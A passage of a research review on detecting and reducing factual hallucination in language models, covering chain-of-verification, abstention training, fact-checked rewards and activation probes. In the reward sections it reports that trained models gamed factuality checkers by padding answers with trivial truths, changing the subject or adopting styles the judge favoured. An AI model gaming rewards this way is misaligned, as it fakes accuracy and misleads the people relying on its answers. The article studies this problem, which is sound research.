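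But inserted mistakes are easier to catch than real ones. When Tsui took errors that models had made and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This isn't quite a test of chain-of-verification, because the wrong answer was still in the prompt, but it suggests that attributing an error to someone else isn't enough to fix most real errors.

### Which errors a fresh question can catch

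Chain-of-verification works best if the model has the right fact stored and would state it in response to a different question. Calderon and colleagues estimated how common such facts are. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete the original Wikipedia passage or answer a question with that passage as context. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer questions in both directions and in different wordings, without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall a quarter to a third without thinking. In principle, a self-check could recover many of these.

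But these were mostly prominent facts from an encyclopedia. Polat and colleagues tested chain-of-verification on a more obscure subject, asking Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B for molecular formulas, crystal symmetry groups and the energies involved in forming compounds. The table shows the share of committed answers that were wrong, pooled across the four models.

| Type of fact | Without checking | Chain-of-verification |
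| --- | --- | --- |
| Molecular formula | 21.7% | 18.8% |
| Crystal symmetry | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Formation energy | 31.3% | 29.5% |

The energy figures come from a reanalysis because the original grading program misread some minus signs. These changes are all small, given that the method took four model calls per answer instead of one. Checking against databases cut formula errors to about 4%.

The pooled result is weak evidence about GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four models, which got only about 1% of formulas wrong to begin with, compared with 46% for Qwen3-235B. The test also removes one of the method's main advantages. When a user asks for the formula of a particular drug, there is no long list to break up or question to reverse, so the obvious verification question is the same question again.

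When Polat and colleagues drew eight answers about each of the rarer compounds, the models usually gave different formulas, and flagging answers with little agreement caught 86% of the errors. The models were mostly guessing, so a fresh question produced another guess. If they had instead learned a wrong formula and repeated it consistently, the new answer would have matched the draft and the check would have wrongly confirmed it.

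An error may come from failing to recall a fact that the model can recall in another context, from a falsehood that it repeats, or from a guess. A self-check can correct the first, will probably confirm the second, and can detect but not fix the third. The model should decline to answer when it would be guessing, but a test for guesses will also withhold some right answers, because those can vary too. Across all the formulas, only 40% of the answers that the agreement test flagged were wrong.

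### Training models to check and abstain

In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) train models to abstain when their own answers conflict. Their method, VeriFY, builds training examples in which a model answers a trivia question, answers a related verification question without seeing its first answer, and then answers the original question again. If the two answers to the original question conflict, the example ends with a refusal. The examples necessarily contain false answers, which the researchers exclude from the training objective so that they serve as context but the model doesn't learn to reproduce them.

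On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, one version of VeriFY cut wrong answers by Google's Gemma-2-9B from 22.0% to 9.7% of all questions, while right answers fell only from 77.0% to 74.3%. A simpler method that abstains when several sampled answers disagree did almost as well on this model, with 74.0% right and 11.3% wrong. VeriFY had a clearer advantage on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The sampling method cut that model's wrong answers from 14.8% to 2.1%, but right answers fell from 79.9% to 58.4%. With VeriFY, 75.0% were right and 10.1% were wrong.

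Training can improve self-checking in reasoning too. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), such training made even small models much better at judging their own solutions. This is evidence against treating Huang and colleagues' conclusion as permanent, but it doesn't show that a model can supply a fact it never learned.

### Reasoning models that check themselves unprompted

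Current reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and often reconsider a step unprompted. This reasoning helps them recall facts, but it may not replace chain-of-verification, because much of the benefit may come from something other than checking.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20.6% correctly with reasoning off and about 28% with it on. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, it got 26.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from extra computation rather than the content of the reasoning. Recalling related facts also helped. Without reasoning, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but it got the right one after listing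 the kings in order.

The same process can spread errors. In the SimpleQA-Verified test, 41.4% of reasoning traces with only correct facts ended in a right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. Harder questions account for some of this difference, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared traces for the same question. A false fact in the reasoning stays in the model's context while it writes its answer, as the draft does in the joint version of chain-of-verification.

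Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not stored. Other studies also suggest that reasoning is less reliable when the answer isn't readily available:

- In *HalluWorld* (2026), thinking reduced Claude Opus 4.6's errors about what it could read off the given context from 3.7% to 1.7%. But errors about cause and effect, which required it to work out what would happen next, rose from 20.1% to 25.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern.
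- In *PhantomBench* (2026), reasoning models hallucinated more than other models when they lacked the relevant knowledge. A larger reasoning budget did not make this worse, so the length of the reasoning can't be the whole explanation.
- *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) describes cases in which Qwen3 models answered a trivia question correctly without thinking and then got it wrong with thinking.

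These comparisons cover reasoning as a whole and don't isolate the moments when a model checks an earlier claim, so they can't show whether those checks help. An informative experiment would have a reasoning model draft an answer, then compare checks made with the draft and its reasoning in view to checks made without them.

### The effect on creative output

EAGLE invents films, so it matters whether checking for errors also makes a model less inventive. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues tested this in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025), using programming problems and short stories on open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Chain-of-verification slightly increased one form of creativity in most models, although they had expected methods that reduce hallucination to suppress creativity.

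On the programming problems, divergent creativity, the production of varied or unusual ideas, rose by up to about 12.5% for the smallest Llama model and by 2–4% for two larger models. For Mistral 7B, the change ranged from a 3% fall to a 2% rise. On the stories, divergent creativity rose by about 5–8% for two Llama models and 2% for Mistral. Convergent creativity, which requires correct code or a coherent story that meets the user's constraints, changed little.

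The measures of divergence are fairly crude. For code, the researchers counted techniques that did not appear in a set of human solutions, whether or not the program worked. For stories, they measured how rarely word sequences repeated. They also compared chain-of-verification with ordinary generation, not with an ordinary second draft, so the gains could come from rewriting rather than verification. Still, the results suggest that self-checking need not make output more uniform.

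## The view that rewards should come from checked facts

A model that checks its own answers will probably confirm a falsehood it has learned as fact, but outside evidence can expose the error. If researchers use the results of outside checks as rewards in training, the model may learn to avoid such errors, and it then doesn't need the checks when it answers users.

It is difficult to turn the results of a fact check into a single reward. A response with nine true claims and one false one could score 0.9 or 0, and the designer also has to decide how to score a claim that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. These choices have large effects on how the trained model writes.

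### Entailment and human labels as rewards

A summary should follow from its article, so an entailment score is a natural reward for summarisation. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) used one to train Google's T5 models on a dataset of BBC news articles. The "summaries" in this dataset are the articles' opening sentences. Only about 20% of them follow from the rest of the article, so a model that imitates them learns to add unsupported details.

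The researchers gave an NLI classifier the article as the premise and the model's summary as the hypothesis. The reward was the logarithm of the entailment score, so a score of 0.9 gave a reward of −0.11, 0.5 gave −0.69 and 0.01 gave −4.6. They also applied a KL penalty. Human raters judged that 27.3% of the summaries contained only information from the article before this training, and 56.6% did afterwards. When the researchers instead used the same classifier to remove unsupported summaries from the training data, the figure was only 31.3%.

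The classifier was much more lenient than the raters, accepting 94.7% of the trained model's summaries on the full test set. Most of the remaining errors were added names, numbers, places or job titles. The classifier had passed most of these, and training can't remove errors that the reward doesn't detect. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never mentioned his job. Roit and colleagues note that he did hold such a post, so the summary was unfaithful to the article but not false. They suspect that the classifier was drawing on its own background knowledge.

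The summaries also got shorter, from about 22 words to 18. The researchers examined 60 cases in which the classifier's verdict changed during training, and in 27 of them the model had dropped a detail. Dropping a detail is often a good way to fix a one-sentence summary, and raters found the new summaries more relevant and concise. But the smallest model, with 220 million parameters, ended up writing summaries half as long as the originals.

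Human labels are a more direct source of rewards. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2024), which the Google team cited alongside EAGLE, used them to build a reward model for image descriptions. Ten people labeled 16,000 descriptions that a model called InstructBLIP had written of 4,000 photographs, marking each segment as accurate, inaccurate or "analysis", meaning interpretation such as a remark about the vibrancy of city life. The researchers then trained a copy of InstructBLIP to predict the labels sentence by sentence.

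Best-of-64 sampling reduced the inaccurate share of the descriptive text from 29% to 13%. With 16 samples the share was already 18%, so the other 48 added fairly little.

The team also trained InstructBLIP directly on the labels, using a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO). Ordinary DPO takes two complete responses to a prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. The variant needs no pairs because it treats each labelled segment separately. For a segment y that follows the text and image x, let

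r = log[ π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

The value r is positive if training has made the segment more probable and negative if it has made it less probable. Training is designed to lower the loss, which is −log σ(βr) for an accurate segment and −log σ(−βr) for an inaccurate one, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β = 0.5. At the start r = 0, so both losses are 0.69. If training cuts the probability of an inaccurate segment to a quarter of its starting value, r is −1.39 and the loss falls to 0.41. The same change to an accurate segment would raise its loss to 1.10.

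This cut the inaccurate share by 41%, from 29% to 17%, without making users wait for 64 samples. The gain disappeared when the researchers also penalised analysis. InstructBLIP often ends a description with a sentence of analysis, and Gunjal and colleagues suspect that suppressing this sentence made the model keep writing after it had no more accurate details to add. Their human evaluation covered only 50 images. They also noticed that descriptions became slightly more generic.

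### Rewarding the share of supported claims

Labelling is expensive, and labels for one model's photo descriptions don't help with questions about history. Automatic fact-checking can cover many more topics. VeriScore (Song and colleagues, 2024) resembles FActScore but extracts only verifiable claims, and it looks for evidence with Google Search instead of in Wikipedia. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta used VeriScore to train Llama-3.1-8B in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2026, first released in 2025).

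The Meta team found that a model can raise a factuality score without becoming more useful, by saying less or changing the subject. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The team's reward has three parts:

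R = F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μW

T is the number of claims in the response, and F is the number that the evidence supports. The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second term rewards detail, but each additional fact adds less. W is 1 if a judge model prefers the response to one from the original model and 0 otherwise, which should discourage changing the subject. A response in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

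The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
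| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone did not make these answers less detailed. The extra 1 in the denominator may have helped, because a fully correct answer scores only 0.5 with one claim but 0.91 with ten. Adding the detail term improved both factual measures but lowered the win rate further. The researchers found that the model was padding its answers with true but general statements, which made them less relevant.

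Adding the relevance term fixed this and lowered precision by less than two points. The team's main model uses the precision and relevance terms but leaves out the detail term. DPO on the same kind of factuality scores reached a similar precision of 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%.

The gains are large, but the team used VeriScore for both the reward and the final measurements. They ran it with different models in training and testing, which reduces the risk that Llama just learned one checker's quirks, but no people checked the answers.

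### Rewarding the absence of contradictions

Chen and colleagues, a different team led by Tong Chen at the University of Washington, give no partial credit. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward works like this:

1. The researchers select prompts from real chatbot conversations whose responses contain checkable facts.
2. For each prompt, they search Google using the response in the dataset and save up to ten pages. They discard prompts with fewer than three.
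3. During training, the model writes eight responses to each prompt.
4. For each response, a search program picks the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages.
5. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, reads the prompt, the response and the passages. The reward is 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 if it doesn't.
6. An algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares each reward with the average for the eight responses. It makes the above-average responses more probable and the others less so.

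Step 4 searches for passages with BM25, which ranks them by the words they share with the response and gives rare words more weight. It does not use embeddings. An embedding search could replace BM25, but Qwen3-32B would still have to judge whether the retrieved passages contradict the response.

Checking the whole response at once is also two to four times faster than extracting and checking each claim. Meta's team cut VeriScore's time per response from about two minutes to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel.

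To compare the two rewards, suppose a user asks who Jane Austen was, and the retrieved pages state that she was born in Hampshire in 1775, wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and *Emma*, and died in Winchester. Response A gets her birthplace, birth year and both novels right, but adds that she kept a parrot as a girl and died in Bath. The pages contradict the claim about Bath and don't mention a parrot. The table compares A with four alternatives. The graded reward uses the settings of Meta's main model (λ = 0, μ = 0.1) and assumes that the judge prefers every response except the refusal over the original model's answer.

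| Response | Supported claims | Graded reward | Binary reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: parrot, died in Bath | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 0 |
| B: no parrot, died in Bath | 4 of 5 | 0.77 | 0 |
| C: parrot, died in Winchester | 5 of 6 | 0.81 | 1 |
| D: no parrot, died in Winchester | 5 of 5 | 0.93 | 1 |
| E: "I don't know" | 0 of 0 | 0 | 1 |

If these five responses form a group, the average graded reward is 0.64. Response A is slightly above that, so GRPO would make it more probable despite its mistake about Bath. Under the binary reward, the average is 0.6, and GRPO would make both A and B less probable.

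But the binary reward, by design, gives C the same score as D, so it does nothing to discourage the invented parrot. Chen and colleagues describe their reward as 1 only for an entirely correct response, but they instruct Qwen3-32B to give 1 even if the documents lack some of the response's information, as long as they don't contradict any of it. This avoids punishing the model for gaps in the saved pages, which come from a search for a different response to the prompt and may not cover every topic the model brings up.

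A refusal also gets the same reward as the best answer, and the KL penalty keeps the model from always refusing. With the best possible balance between reward and penalty, right answers and refusals keep the same ratio as in the original model. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, answers wrongly 60% of the time and declines 10% of the time. With a small β, the wrong answers nearly disappear, leaving about 75% right answers and 25% refusals. If the original model is instead wrong 95% of the time and otherwise declines, the trained model almost always declines. Real training only approximates this balance, but it explains how one reward can encourage answers to some questions and refusals to others.

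Longer responses are less likely to earn the reward. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of contradicting the evidence, a response with 10 claims earns the reward about 60% of the time, and one with 30 claims about 21%. In one test, training with β = 0.001 produced very short, uninformative answers, and raising β to 0.003 prevented this.

### How binary and graded rewards compare

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. The long-form figure is the share of claims that failed the check, averaged over biographies and a benchmark of mostly obscure subjects. The short-form figure is the share of questions with a wrong answer. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers Qwen3-8B's responses over those of a fixed comparison model.

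| Reward | Long-form hallucination | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The binary reward cut long-form hallucination by 39.3% in relative terms. VeriScore cut it by about 34%, but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% for the binary reward. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, VeriScore lowered the AlpacaEval score by only about 8%, but its hallucination rate was 46.9%, compared with 37.7% for the binary reward.

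The claims that the binary reward removed from the biographies were mostly false. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The average number of incorrect claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5.

Much of the short-form gain comes from refusing to answer. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of the questions after training. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions, and right answers from about 20% to 18%. When told to guess anyway, the model got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so training hadn't erased the answers.

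The main argument for the binary reward is that padding can't raise it. A response with ten claims, five of them false, has a precision of 50%. Adding ten trivial truths raises precision to 75% without correcting any of the false ones, while the binary reward stays at 0. Chen and colleagues did find that their VeriScore-trained model wrote more superficial and general text.

Still, the AlpacaEval comparison may be unfair to graded rewards. Chen and colleagues appear to have used VeriScore without the relevance term, and adding that term raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% in Meta's experiments. Some of the 22.8% loss may come from leaving it out.

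In their other experiments, turning VeriScore into a binary reward with a cutoff at 0.5 still made responses worse. So did having Qwen3-32B rate the whole response from 0 to 10, because the trained model learned to write in styles that the checker scored highly. When the reward was the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict, the model produced correct but less relevant statements. The original binary reward's success therefore seems to depend on both checking the whole response and giving no partial credit. None of these experiments compared it with Meta's full reward.

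All-or-nothing scoring also gives GRPO no training signal when all eight responses to a prompt contain an error, because they all score 0. If each response has a 2% chance of passing, this happens about 85% of the time. A graded reward can still favour the response with the fewest errors.

*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) goes further by rewarding individual statements. Its method compares each statement with reference documents, labels it on a five-step scale from correct to wrong, and rates its importance from 1 to 5. It then attaches a reward to the token where the statement ends, so training can target the part of the response that was wrong. A separate reward for informative sentences discourages very brief answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the factual precision of biographies rose from 48.7% to 55.8%,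 but the number of wrong claims fell only from 12.5 to 11.0.

An independent comparison found hardly any difference between the binary reward and VeriScore. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained several models with each and measured an F1 score that combines factual precision with helpfulness. They define helpfulness as the number of supported claims divided by the number expected in a good answer, capped at 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose from 61.5 to 68.0 with VeriScore and 68.1 with the binary reward. Neither reward made much difference for Qwen3-8B, which went from 65.6 to 65.2 with VeriScore and 65.8 with the binary reward.

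The Qwen3-8B result is difficult to reconcile with the original one. If a good biography should have 20 supported claims, the counts that Chen and colleagues report imply a rise in F1 from about 35 to 51. Luo and colleagues found a change from 39.90 to 40.05. They may have used different training prompts or settings, but the gain evidently isn't automatic. But F1 doesn't measure overall response quality, where the binary reward had its largest advantage.

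### Requiring support for every claim

A stricter binary reward would also penalise the parrot. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a long response a reward of 1 only if the evidence supports every claim in it. With this reward, the share of Qwen3-4B's responses fully supported by a document in the prompt rose from 47.1% to 82.4%, while the average number of claims per response fell from 8.5 to 4.5. On LongFact, a set of open-ended questions without a document, the share of fully correct responses rose from 38.0% to 74.7% and the average number of claims fell from 22.6 to 11.2.

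The accuracy figures count any response without claims as correct, including refusals. The trained model refused about 30% of the questions in another test, which asked for biographies.

The researchers tried to prevent short answers by subtracting up to 0.2 for a lack of detail, but the penalty was probably too small. A short answer that is certain to pass earns at least 0.8, while a detailed one earns 1 if every claim passes and 0 otherwise. If the short answer takes the full penalty, the detailed one has the higher expected reward only when its chance of passing is above 80%. The researchers also trained without a KL penalty, so nothing else kept the model at its earlier level of detail.

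For short questions, the team gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. A guess therefore earns more on average than a refusal whenever its chance of being right is above 10%, whereas under the binary retrieval-augmented reward a refusal always earns at least as much as a guess. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 18.8% and its right answers rose from 33.7% to 41.2%, though it had trained on questions from the same collection. On SimpleQA, where it could answer very few questions, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 5.0%, but right answers also fell, from 2.7% to 0.7%.

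Much of the same team returned to the problem of missing information a year later. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash list the required and optional points for a good answer to each question. The coverage score is 0.8 times the share of required points in the answer. If the answer includes all of them, optional points can add as much as 0.2. An answer with three of four required points scores 0.6, and one with all four and half the optional points scores 0.9.

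The researchers then combined this with the strict support check and a judge's preference:

R = 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W

G is 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 otherwise, C is coverage, and W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. An answer with one unsupported sentence can still earn up to 0.5. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, with win rates against a fixed comparison model on creative-writing prompts.

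| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Claims per answer | Creative-writing win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| Support, coverage and preference | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |

The support-only reward halved the creative-writing win rate, which shows that some factual feedback harms creativity. The Google team had hoped that feedback could improve creative writing and reduce hallucination together. Chain-of-verification did not reduce creativity in tests by Banerjee and colleagues, but they measured the variety of ideas and wording rather than which story a judge preferred.

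The combined reward avoids the damage, but it improves support by only 6 points instead of 20. The trade-off was less severe for another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. An equal mix of support and coverage raised its fully supported answers from 20.6% to 49.9%, almost as much as the support-only reward did, and coverage also increased. However, the model's creative-writing win rate fell from 4.6% to 2.8%, so Wang and colleagues prefer the version with the judge, which improved all of these measures for both models.

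### Checking the facts before training

The retrieval-based rewards described so far all require searching for documents or rereading them for every response during training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, check facts against documents only once, before training starts. Their method is meant to make a model state more of the facts it has already learned and make fewer claims that go beyond them.

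For each question, the original model writes eight answers, and a checker compares their claims with Wikipedia. The supported claims become a checklist for that question. The researchers also use the supported and refuted claims to train a small truthfulness model, which estimates whether a claim is true from the claim alone. A probe that reads the main model's activations could supply a similar score.

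During reinforcement learning, the main part of the reward is

R = ¼ · recall + ¼ · precision + ½ · truthfulness

Recall is the share of the checklist that the response states correctly. Precision is the share of the checklist items it addresses that it gets right. Truthfulness is the truthfulness model's average score for all claims in the response, including those not on the checklist. Suppose a checklist has ten facts, and a response states six correctly, gets one wrong and leaves out three. Recall is 0.6 and precision is 6/7, or about 0.86. If the average truthfulness score is 0.8, the reward is about 0.76. Smaller terms cover writing quality, format and length.

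With this reward, the FActScore of Qwen2.5-14B rose from 46.8% to 61.2%, compared with 54.8% when the researchers used FActScore itself as the reward. On LongFact, recall rose from 0.61 to 0.78 and precision from 0.69 to 0.70. Chain-of-verification did poorly on the same model, leaving FActScore at 46.0% and cutting LongFact recall to 0.38. This may be partly because the base model had not been trained to follow instructions. On the instruction-trained version, the new reward raised FActScore only from 61.1% to 65.0%, but raised LongFact recall from 0.41 to 0.69.

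Both halves of the reward are necessary. With the truthfulness model alone, FActScore reached 69.6%, but recall on a set of Wikipedia-based questions fell from 0.66 to 0.37. With the checklist alone, FActScore was only 48.8%. After about 20 hours of preparation, computing the full reward takes about 2 seconds per response, compared with nearly 11 for VeriScore on the same setup.

The drawback of this saving is that the truthfulness model scores new claims without access to evidence. Li and colleagues acknowledge that treating the original model's knowledge as a guide to truth could reinforce its mistakes, although the Wikipedia check should remove some of them. The method also can't teach the model new facts, since the checklist contains only claims the model has already written.

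The strongest results in the comparison by Luo and colleagues come from using checked facts as training examples instead of rewards. In their method, calibration-aware generation, VeriScore checks each step of a model's reasoning, and the researchers label the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the model's answer, removing or softening anything that came from an unreliable step. The model trains on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answers. It learns to label its own steps as it writes them and to leave the doubtful ones out of its answer, without searching for evidence.

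This raised average F1 from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with about 68 for either reward. Qwen3-8B, which had gained nothing from the rewards, went from 65.6 to 69.1, and to 70.6 after further training with a larger model as its teacher. The labels themselves seem to matter, since Qwen3-14B's biography score was 48.1 instead of 54.7 when it was trained on the rewritten answers without labels. Answers from the Qwen3 models became 56–63% shorter, but F1 depends on the number of supported claims as well as precision, so the models can't have achieved these scores just by saying less.

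## The view that a model's internal activations already carry the signal

A language model can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one, but its internal activations may differ between the two. If they reflect uncertainty that the text doesn't show, a detector could measure it directly, without searching for documents or asking the model to review its draft. Some researchers look for this signal by sampling several answers to the same question and measuring how much they differ. Others train probes on the activations behind a single answer.

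Most of these studies report AUROC, or AUC, which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Disagreement among sampled answers

A model that lacks the information to answer a question tends to give different answers each time. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call such arbitrary wrong answers confabulations. For example, when they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one.

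Their measure, semantic entropy, ignores differences in wording. They sample ten answers and put two in the same group if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

Suppose we ask a model ten times where Jane Austen died. It answers Winchester six times, Bath three times and London once. The semantic entropy is 0.6×0.51 + 0.3×1.20 + 0.1×2.30, or about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers were Winchester and 2.30 if they were ten different places. Without the grouping step, ten differently worded answers that all meant Winchester would also score 2.30. This version counts answers, while the standard version weights them by the model's own probabilities. The two performed similarly.

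Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping. A simple classifier trained on activations also scored 0.69, and it did worse on questions unlike its training data. Semantic entropy needs no training data, but it can group answers incorrectly. When one answer gave 1998 as the launch year of a television service and others gave 1 October 1998, the method grouped them separately and wrongly predicted a confabulation.

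Semantic entropy compares the answers as text. EigenScore, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) at Alibaba Cloud introduced in *INSIDE*, measures how widely the answers spread out in the model's own embedding space. Each answer's embedding is its last token's activations in the middle layer. The team subtracts the mean of each embedding's entries, then puts the dot products between all pairs of K embeddings into a matrix Σ. The score is

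E = (1/K) ln det(Σ + αI)

Here I is the identity matrix, and α = 0.001 keeps the determinant above zero. The score equals the average logarithm of the matrix's eigenvalues, which are large when the embeddings point in many different directions.

If two answers have embeddings that are of length 1 after the subtraction and point in the same direction, the eigenvalues are 2.001 and 0.001, and the score is (0.69 − 6.91)/2, or −3.11. If the embeddings are at right angles, both eigenvalues are 1.001 and the score is about 0. A high score therefore indicates disagreement. Unlike semantic entropy, EigenScore does not require deciding whether two answers mean the same thing.

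With ten answers per question, EigenScore's AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.84 on four question sets and three models from 2022 and 2023. It clearly beat comparing the answers' wording on most of them. On TriviaQA, where answers are only a word or two long, average token probability worked about as well as EigenScore. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for semantic entropy because the models and the tests of correctness differ.

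EigenScore detects hallucination by comparing a model's answers with each other in an embedding space, rather than with a reference text. It requires ten answers to every question. *D-Score* (2026) describes a related measure that needs only a single pass through one text and no trained probe.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Agreement among answers is not evidence of truth if the model has learned a falsehood. If all ten answers name Bath, semantic entropy is 0 and EigenScore is close to its minimum, just as if they had all named Winchester. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy doesn't help with consistent errors. Chain-of-verification has the same weakness.

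Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 more answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the model's main answer. The table gives the range of AUROC scores for four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
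| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

A score below 0.5 means the wrong answers looked safer than the right ones. This is largely due to how the team selected the errors, since the self-consistent errors all have full agreement while some right answers vary. How common such errors are matters more. In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that vary became much rarer as models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly in number. Sampling may therefore catch a smaller share of better models' errors.

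The Alibaba team anticipated this problem. They suspected that extreme activations make a model overconfident, so they capped the highest and lowest 0.2% of values before computing EigenScore. This raised AUROC by only about one point, measured across all errors rather than specifically on repeated ones.

Probes lose accuracy on repeated errors too, but they remain far better than guessing. A probe learns from answers that someone has labelled right or wrong, so it doesn't need the model's answers to differ from one another.

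### Probes that flag errors during writing

Probes can also work on a single answer while the model is writing it. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates, citations and similar details, which they call entities. To get labels, they had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web for evidence of each entity in a large set of long answers. For each token, the simplest probe computes

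p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at that token in a layer near the end of the model, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The function σ is the one in Gunjal's training loss, and it turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. An entity's risk score is the highest p among its tokens, because the error may lie in only one of them, such as the last digits of a year.

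On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, this probe had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. A second probe, which also adds small trainable components to the model, reached 0.90. At a false positive rate of 10%, the second probe caught 72% of invented entities, the first caught 65%, and semantic entropy caught 39%.

The stronger probe catches 72% of invented entities but still raises many false alarms. In an answer with 100 entities, 20 of them invented, it would catch about 14 of the invented ones but also flag 8 of the 80 real ones, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong. The labels are also imperfect. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling procedure caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Because the probes target invented entities, they may miss a false relation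 between two real ones, such as Austen and Bath.

Obeso and colleagues also tried using the probe to make a model abstain. On SimpleQA, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping it whenever the probe rated a token too risky raised accuracy on the questions it still answered. But reducing hallucination meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical.

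Errors are easier to detect once the model has written them. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DSVD*, compared probes that read the activations before an answer with probes that also had the model's answer. AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.87 on science questions and from 0.68 to 0.76 on TriviaQA. If a model places an Australian bridge in New Zealand, the words "located in New" are not yet clearly wrong.

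Their method therefore corrects mistakes after the model makes them. When a probe flags any of the last ten tokens, the system deletes them, generates five possible continuations and chooses one by combining its probability with the probe's risk score. Running the probes adds about 5% to generation time, not counting any rewriting. However, the gains in long text were small. The factual precision of Llama-3-8B's biographies rose from 35.9% to 37.7%. A probe can find an error that the model can't fix, because all five continuations may lack the right fact.

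*HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) reports much better early detection for models that answer questions about images. Its probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.93 before the model wrote any tokens. However, the researchers split one pool of benchmark questions at random into training and test sets, so the probes may partly have learned which kinds of question each model tends to get wrong.

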